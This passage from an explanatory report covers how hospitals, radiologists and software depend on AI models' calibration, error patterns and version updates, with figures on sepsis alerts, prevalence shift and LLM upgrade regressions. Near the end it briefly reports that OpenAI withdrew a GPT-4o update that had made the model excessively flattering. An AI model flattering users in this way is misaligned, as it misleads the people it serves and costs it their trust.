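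Evidence from other models and hospitals is just as uneven. According to TechTarget, a Northwell Health review of 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The review covered studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, so most of them probably tested the first version. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Part of that advantage may come from the setting, since Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's model did better in emergency departments (0.90) than in intensive care (0.76).

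### Prevalence shift in medical imaging

Developers of image classifiers often train and test on collections with far more disease than a clinic sees. Godau and colleagues studied the effects of this mismatch on 30 medical image classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) and its journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025). They found that a change in prevalence made the scores miscalibrated, moved the best cut-off away from the one developers had tuned, and made some performance measures misleading about the new clinic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on early oesophageal cancer, cites their work for the same three concerns. Godau and colleagues propose estimating the new clinic's prevalence and adjusting the trained classifier to it, which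 requires no newly labelled images.

The estimate can be wrong when something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose a clinic infers prevalence from the share of scans that the classifier flags. With the sensitivity and specificity in the worked example, the classifier flags 17% of scans at 10% prevalence and 11.4% at 2%. If prevalence stays at 10% but a new scanner lowers sensitivity to 0.60 and raises specificity to 0.94, the classifier also flags 11.4% of scans. The clinic would conclude that prevalence had fallen to 2% and lower every patient's estimated risk, although 53% of its alerts are now correct.

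*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method intended to distinguish prevalence shifts, changes in image characteristics and mixtures of the two before anyone chooses a fix. The distinction matters because methods that make images from different scanners look alike reduce the effects of a scanner change but fail when prevalence has changed. The method's developers report accurate results on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images across five types of real-world shift.

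### Recalibrating, moving the cut-off and measuring net benefit

A hospital with local outcome data can use it to recalibrate the model, with methods such as Platt scaling. Doctors can then use different risk thresholds for different actions. Recalibration also handles changes that the odds correction cannot, but it needs enough cases. At 2% prevalence, a hospital needs data on about 5,000 patients to get 100 cases.

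Setting a local cut-off is simpler and is enough when the score triggers only one action. But a cut-off chosen to reach a set sensitivity, such as the 60% in the study by Wong and colleagues, does not account for harms. At Michigan, that cut-off leads to about seven false alerts for each correct one, which may be acceptable when the alert prompts a quick bedside check but not when it prompts treatment with a risky drug.

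Decision-curve analysis changes neither the scores nor the cut-off. It estimates whether acting on them does more good than harm, using

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × *p_t* / (1 − *p_t*),

where TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alerts among *n* patients and *p_t* is the risk threshold. The last factor is the ratio *H*/*B* from the threshold rule above. Analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare it with acting on everyone and acting on no one.

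In the worked example, a threshold of 20% gives false alerts a weight of 0.25. At 10% prevalence, the net benefit is 0.080 − 0.090 × 0.25 = 0.058. At 2% prevalence, it is 0.016 − 0.098 × 0.25 = −0.009, so acting on the alerts is worse than acting on no one, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. In general, acting on alerts is better than acting on no one only if the PPV is higher than the risk threshold.

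This rule helps to interpret Dutta and colleagues' results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham. A cut-off of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases by the research definition and flagged 21% of all visits, with a PPV of 11%. Alerts at that cut-off are worth acting on only if the action has a risk threshold below 11%. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any cut-off, and the decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds.

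They also caution that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The expected calibration error was 0.05. If they calculated it in the usual way, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

Net benefit can also help doctors choose between models when other measures are inconclusive. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for prostate cancer, one of which has a better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but is somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor cannot tell from these facts which model to use, but can from a decision curve. The answer depends on the thresholds that doctors and patients consider reasonable and on the prevalence in the data, so a curve drawn for one hospital may not apply to another.

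None of these checks stays valid indefinitely. The performance of a national risk algorithm for US veterans drifted only slightly between 2016 and 2019, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Change can also be abrupt. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, after nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the new mix of patients as a possible cause of the overalerting, but notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched.

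### When alerts change the data

Recalibration, local cut-offs and decision curves all rely on recorded outcomes, and a useful alert changes those outcomes. Take the 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence again, and suppose staff treat everyone the model flags and prevent the condition in half of the 80 who would have developed it. The hospital now records 60 cases instead of 100. The PPV appears to have fallen from 47% to 24%, and sensitivity from 80% to 67%, although the model is as good as before. If the hospital recalibrates on these records, it will lower the scores of the patients whom the alerts are helping, and staff may then stop treating them.

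Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

The bias can also make a model look better than it is. The research definition of sepsis requires a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case may be recorded as sepsis. The alerts were live during Wong and colleagues' study, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They consider a large effect less likely because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

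Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. A hospital can do this before launch, but it becomes harder to justify once staff depend on the alerts. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would also give unbiased data, but it could put those patients at risk.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. In the example, the alerts prevented cases in 4% of all patients and flagged 17%, so the corrected PPV is 0.235 + 0.04/0.17 = 0.47, the true value. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations. It needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which requires the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both treatment and outcome. It also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital visit, so it does not yet apply to a sepsis model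 that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

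## How people read a model's confidence and errors

Hospital staff who receive a model's alerts are consumers of its output, just as a filter or a planner is, and they too rely on properties that nobody guaranteed. A person may assume that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, that its mistakes are unrelated to their own, or that a long, fluent answer is more likely to be right. Researchers can read a filter's assumptions from its equations, but to find a person's they have to change what the person sees and record how their judgement changes.

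### The radiology experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of chest X-ray readings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's health system. For each condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The study's AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which also gives a probability for each condition.

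CheXpert uses only the image. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment varied both kinds of information, so radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the history, or with both. It had three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
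- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as each answer's agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

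The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly and they were about 4% slower. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so it gave them useful information that the AI lacked. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading reached an AUC of 0.88, so there was something to gain from using both.

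The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. They helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An earlier study, *Why not both?* (2023), also found that people benefited mainly when they were uncertain and the model was confident. Extra information should not make radiologists worse on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the harm suggests that they combined it incorrectly.

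### Underweighting the AI and counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' judgements with a weighted version of the odds rule that a fusion module uses:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A reader who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they have already seen in the X-ray. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists gave far too little weight to the AI's prediction, an error the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated that prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

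In this model, underweighting alone would not make a radiologist's decisions worse, because they would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Assuming independence can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 60% while the AI says 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for the condition because it is above the 10% base rate, so the formula with the fitted weights raises the radiologist's estimate to 67%. But if the AI usually gives well over 30% to images that this radiologist rates at 60%, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

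The researchers estimated that assuming independence pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the prediction increased the average error by 0.042; the overall average error was 0.22. In another 25%, the assumption pointed in the right direction without overshooting, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52%, it pointed in the right direction but could overshoot, and the average error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects almost cancel.

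This is an assumption mismatch about the error distribution, like the one between two detectors that miss the same pedestrian. Better documentation might not have prevented it. In training, the radiologists learned about the AI's measured performance, saw 50 example cases and learned that the AI used only the X-ray. This was enough to infer that its evidence overlapped with theirs, but on average they did not allow for the overlap.

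The explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers had not registered this model in advance and compared only a few versions of it. Two later papers re-analysed the same data, so neither is an independent replication. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found suggestive evidence of updating patterns that also appeared in its own experiment. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from the AI.

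Experience may reduce the underweighting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. This drop doesn't show that they had learned which findings to trust, because the number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, and busier people may accept more findings.

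### Confidence inferred from a written answer

Unlike CheXpert, which displayed a probability, a language model usually gives its users only text, although it assigns a probability to each possible answer internally. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the confidence people inferred from the text. In the main experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

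The table shows calibration error (ECE) and AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. The "matched wording" rows are explained below.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE / AUC | PaLM 2: ECE / AUC | GPT-4o: ECE / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.78 |
| People's, default explanations | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
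| People's, matched wording | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

With default explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the overestimation may be due to the choice of questions, because the experiment included unusually many on which the models were unsure, in order to cover all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o got 85% of a broad trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual performance would overestimate its accuracy. The choice of questions cannot explain all of the overestimation, because people misjudged PaLM 2 most, and its accuracy was almost the same on the full set (51%) and the selected questions (50%).

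The researchers then varied the explanations. Each one said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was either long, short or without reasoning. Participants responded strongly to these phrases. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning).

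Since people respond to expressions of doubt, a developer could make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched, which gave the figures in the last row of the table. They chose the cut-offs between the three wordings using the same responses they then evaluated, so the figures are somewhat too favorable. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's confidence still matched the model's accuracy better than with default explanations (ECE 0.20, AUC 0.65).

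Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful did little to help them find a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

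### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence scores if they quickly find out whether the model's answers were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants an AI's answers to a visual task, each with a confidence score, and asked them to judge whether the AI was correct. Each participant made 50 judgments and learned the correct result immediately after each one. The AI was right half the time. One group saw reasonable scores, a second saw scores that were too high, and a third saw scores that were too low. A fourth group saw reversed scores, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

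| AI's scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, participants took a score of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. Li and Steyvers modelled the participants' learning as a gradual change in an offset and a slope applied to the score's log odds. Platt scaling makes the same correction, so the participants were in effect doing it in their heads. In the group that saw reversed scores, 44% never learned to judge the AI well, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

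The task was much easier than reading X-rays. A perfect observer could have used the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time, and participants had no useful information of their own to combine with the scores. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a reading was right, or never find out. A model update can also make a learned correction obsolete.

### Where calibrated confidence did not help

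Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used rain forecasts and loan decisions to test whether making a model's scores more accurate changes how people act on them. Isotonic regression reduced the rain model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. The researchers concluded that calibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the predictions. It also made no apparent difference to how much people said they trusted the model.

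Their decisions did follow the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, so the display exaggerates them. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, the display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%. Making decisions follow a model more closely does not necessarily make them better, however. The adjusted number is also no longer calibrated, so a program that used it would have the same problem described earlier for fusion modules.

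Nizri and colleagues also review a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence improved the accuracy of people's final decisions. This makes sense if people give the AI's advice too little weight, because exaggeration compensates. The benefit may not last, since participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment soon learned to discount inflated scores. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, also in the review, showing confidence helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Zhang and colleagues explained that, for joint decisions to improve, people also need knowledge the model lacks.

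A calibrated score can also mislead in the cases where it matters, when the user disagrees with the model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and 80 are right. A user agrees with 80 of the answers, of which 74 are right, and disagrees with the other 20, of which only 6 are right. The score is calibrated across the 100 answers, but a user who defers to the model whenever it is 80% confident will switch to a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 disagreements. These figures are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever the user's judgement reflects information that the score leaves out.

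A calibrated score may also fail to separate good answers from bad ones, as with the detector that scored every box 0.3. The theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) predicts that people can do better with a less accurate assistant whose confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

People may also pay little attention to a model's confidence score. In human-AI quiz teams, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy,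 which was 48.8%. The more confident they had been before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting recommendation.

### Changing who decides

The alternative is to give each case to either a person or the AI, rather than asking people to combine the two sources. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, assigning cases based on the AI's prediction. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate policy made fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

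For experts with information of their own, this policy is more promising than a better display, but nobody tried it on patients. It treats each condition separately, but one X-ray can raise several questions, so a radiologist may still have to read it for the rest after the AI has handled one. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the AI had already taken the easy cases. The policy is best only while radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who can see the prediction, so training them could be the better option.

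Handing over cases also requires someone suitable to take them. The participants in the language-model experiments knew less than the models, so sending them the doubtful questions would not have helped. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sends such cases to experts instead. It uses experts' evaluations of past AI outputs to decide which new answers to release without review, while limiting the error rate among the released answers.

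The process that assigns cases to the AI or a radiologist also uses the AI's score, so a fixed cut-off for automation can go wrong when the patient population changes, just as an alert threshold can. But no radiologist would be reading the automated cases to notice the errors.

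## Model updates that break the systems around them

People who work with a model learn which of its answers to trust, and engineers tune thresholds and filters to its scores. A new version can be more accurate and meet the same specification, yet make the whole system worse because it makes different mistakes, which the specification doesn't rule out.

### How a better version does harm

Retraining a model changes which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, each detector misses 1,000, including 109 that both miss. After retraining, the first detector misses only 800, but the second also misses 200 of those. Although the first detector now misses a fifth fewer people, the number missed by both has nearly doubled.

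A model's scores can also change while their consumers keep the same thresholds. Küppers's tracker lost real objects when the scores were corrected but the cut-off stayed at 0.5.

Consumers that have learned to compensate for old errors are especially vulnerable to updates. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gives the example of a model whose input comes from a miscalibrated source. The model has probably fitted itself to the miscalibration, so a silent update that corrects the source will disrupt it. In the fusion module described earlier, engineers divide the detector's logits by 2.12, which corrects an inflated score of 0.95 to 0.80. If a new detector already outputs 0.80, the old correction lowers it to 0.66. Two such detections then fuse to 0.79 instead of 0.94, and the module computes a 21% chance that the road is empty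 when the true figure is 6%.

A team that needs a slightly different prediction may train a small second model to correct the first one's output, and another team may then train a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a "correction cascade". It can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend training the original model to handle the different cases, or building a separate model.

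A model's developers may not even know who uses its predictions. If the model writes them to a shared log, other teams can start reading the log without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems undeclared consumers. They suggest access restrictions or strict service agreements, which force teams to identify themselves, because developers can't test an update against systems they don't know about.

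### Counting new failures

Comparing two accuracy figures does not reveal how many cases have newly gone wrong. For that, developers have to run both versions on the same cases. Suppose there are 1,000, with these illustrative results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

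Accuracy rises by 3 points, from 90% to 93%. The new version fixes 70 old errors and introduces 40 new ones.

Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right, which in this example is 860/900, or 95.6%. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, pair it with backward error compatibility (BEC), the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. Here BEC is 30/70, or 43%, so more than half of the new version's errors are new to consumers. BEC matters most for very accurate models, where BTC can be close to 100% even if nearly every error is new.

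A negative flip is a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which here is 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right instead, which gives 4.4%. A contract that limits the rate therefore has to specify the denominator.

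If the two versions made errors independently, the new one would fail on 7% of the 900 cases the old one got right, or 63 cases. Forty is fewer than that but still well above zero.

All of these measures treat every case alike, but a consumer relies on the model more in some cases than in others. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), therefore defines two kinds of compatibility. An update is globally compatible if it introduces no new errors, and locally compatible with a particular user if it introduces none in the cases where that user trusts the model. BTC would be 95.6% whether the 40 new failures all fell where a doctor always double-checks the model or all fell where she never does.

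### A more accurate assistant and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Paid workers labeled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer by a method that always succeeded but earned nothing. Always accepting would earn nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

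After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made errors on the same kind of object as before. A second group got a compatible update, which made errors on only a subset of those objects, such as small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which made errors on objects that workers had learned to trust Marvin with. Workers with the compatible update did better than before. Those with the incompatible one did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin, though their performance later levelled off.

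The design isolates the effect of compatibility well. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so no worker could become an expert, and workers learned immediately whether an answer was right. The disruption could be milder for a doctor, who has her own expertise to fall back on, or it could last much longer, because she may wait weeks for feedback.

The same researchers measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They trained a classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

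| Prediction task | Type of model | AUC, old → new | Compatibility (BTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 76% |

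These figures are probably worse than a typical update would produce, since few teams would deploy a model trained on 200 examples. Some of the lost compatibility may also come from scores that shifted as a group. Such a shift can move cases across the cut-off that BTC depends on without changing AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks cases.

Srivastava and colleagues tested an "update" in which only the random seed changed. They trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same 6,000 credit records and tested them on 1,973 others. Both models in a pair had an average accuracy of 70.5%, but BTC was only 94.5%, so the second model misclassified about 76 people whom the first had classified correctly. The flips clustered near the decision boundary, but in some cases one of the models had been highly confident.

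They then simulated teams that enlarge a small, clean dataset with more but messier data. In experiments on handwritten digits, photographs of objects and film reviews, compatibility fell while accuracy rose. For the film reviews, they flipped the labels of some training reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they flipped 40% to 47% of these reviews' labels, the new model was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies, so checking accuracy class by class would not have revealed the decline.

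Their last experiment includes a consumer of the model's output, a company that reads receipts with character-recognition software and checks the text against a list of fake company names, such as "Nlke" with a lower-case L. The researchers trained the new version on five times as much data, in which they had swapped a quarter of the labels for certain look-alike characters. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, with a BTC of 89%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%, and on the lower-case L from 77% to 17%. The estimated chance of misreading "Nlke", and so letting the receipt through, rose from 55% to 86%. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the accuracies of the individual characters, which assumes that misreadings are independent. They also chose the swapped characters to make the point, so the results show how an update can cause this failure but give little evidence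 of how often it happens.

### Training against new errors

Bansal and colleagues proposed a simple change to retraining. If L is the ordinary loss on a training example, they minimise

L + λ × 1[old version right] × L,

where the bracketed term is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 otherwise. An error on one of those examples then counts 1 + λ times. Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but pushing for high compatibility cost much more. Srivastava and colleagues found that the penalty helped on their noisy photographs too, although accuracy on the affected classes stayed below what clean data would have given.

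Yan and colleagues got a smaller benefit from the same idea. Their preferred method, focal distillation, trains the new network to produce outputs close to the old network's, with six times as much weight on examples the old one got right. The table shows results for an image classifier retrained with the same design and data on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Method | New version's error rate | Negative flip rate |
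|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on examples the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| 16 networks averaged, in both versions | 26.0% | 1.7% |

On a second dataset of plants and animals, extra weight alone raised the flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that penalising new errors worked better than imitating the old model. This is probably because their old models were poor and badly calibrated, which made them less useful to imitate.

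The drawback of focal distillation is clearer when the new version is a larger network. When a 50-layer network replaced an 18-layer one, focal distillation cut the flip rate from the 4.9% seen with ordinary retraining to 2.9%, but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%. Given the old version's error rate of 30.2%, these figures imply that ordinary retraining fixed 9.3% of all cases and focal distillation only 6.6%. Focal distillation therefore avoided about 2 new failures per 100 images but lost nearly 3 fixes. That tradeoff is good for a consumer that has adapted closely to the old version but bad for a new customer.

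Averaging the outputs of many networks avoids this trade-off but multiplies the computation required. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes alternatives that need less computation, such as averaging the weights of several new models into one, which reduced flips as much as running all of them did.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to language models. Developers often specialise a general model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task, and must retrain the adapter whenever the general model changes. The method adds a further round of training, in which the new adapter learns from the new version on the tokens (words or pieces of words) it predicts correctly and from the old version on the rest. This cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Echterhoff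 and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, since users may have found ways to cope with the old mistake.

Whoever trains the model has to do all of this work. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) points out that most such methods use the old model as a reference, which is hard when its owner keeps the weights private.

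### Hosted language models

Many companies now build software on language models that run on a provider's servers. The provider decides when to change or withdraw the model. It knows almost nothing about what each customer's software relies on, so nearly every customer is in effect an undeclared consumer.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave early evidence of the consequences of model updates by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks.

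In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions. They asked each model every question 50 times because answers vary even when the model version stays the same. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

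| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
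| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made the model reliably worse at some questions, even when it raised the average score. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline, so the percentages are probably lower for easy, routine work.

The harm from an upgrade also depends on who or what uses the output. In the last row, the fall was 3.9 points when Xu and Wu required the exact format, but 0.04 points when they tolerated small formatting differences. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but a program might stop working. The effect of an upgrade also varies with the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used language models to judge whether documents match a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with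 one prompt and 11.5% with another.

Providers have acknowledged some regressions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, although the company's evaluations and small-scale user tests had looked good. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks, one of which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst hour. In July 2026, according to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher. He was talking about usage quotas, not answer quality, but relying on an average quality score can lead to the same oversight.

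### Pinning, testing and gradual release

The easiest defence is to pin a version, which means requesting a specific dated model instead of the newest one. Pinning gives the consumer time, but the provider can still change the servers and software that run the model. Anthropic's bugs came from changes of this kind. Sculley and colleagues note that frozen versions also go stale, and that maintaining several at once takes extra work.

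Pinning also ends when the provider retires the model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI switched off GPT-4.5-preview in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A consumer that has skipped several versions then has to adapt to all the changes at once, before the retirement date.

A regression suite is a set of test cases that the consumer owns and runs on each new version to find out what will break before switching to it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports on Tursio, a company that makes search software for businesses. Tursio's prompts passed every test in its suite on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The comparison favors the old model because Tursio had refined its prompts on that model until they were stable. Even so, the failures stopped Tursio's automated release process.

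Running each test once is not enough for a language model. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each version, they saw 175 changes from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions where the new version was reliably worse, and 8 were on questions where it was better. The single draws also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. A team can feasibly repeat runs for a short list of cases that must not fail and reject a version that fails any of them, whatever its average score, but this won't catch failures in cases nobody thought to include.

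Gradual release can catch some of what the suite misses. The consumer sends a small share of real requests to the new version, or runs both versions on the same requests and acts only on the old one's answers. The second method is safer, and its results take little time to review. In the 1,000 cases above, every new failure is among the cases where the two versions disagree, so reviewers need to check only those. Gradual release will still miss rare failures. If an update breaks one request in 10,000 and the new version handles 1,000 requests a day, the first failure will take about ten days to appear.

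If an update goes wrong, returning to the old version can cause further errors. In the study of search relevance, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. That loss would affect consumers that had already adapted to the new version.

Developers can also keep both versions and send only risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict which cases will flip, using open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities had diverged were more often useful. No signal was best for every task or every update. They demonstrated the fallback only as a proof of concept. It requires the models' internal probabilities and an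 old version that still runs, so few customers of hosted models could use it.

### A US rule for medical updates

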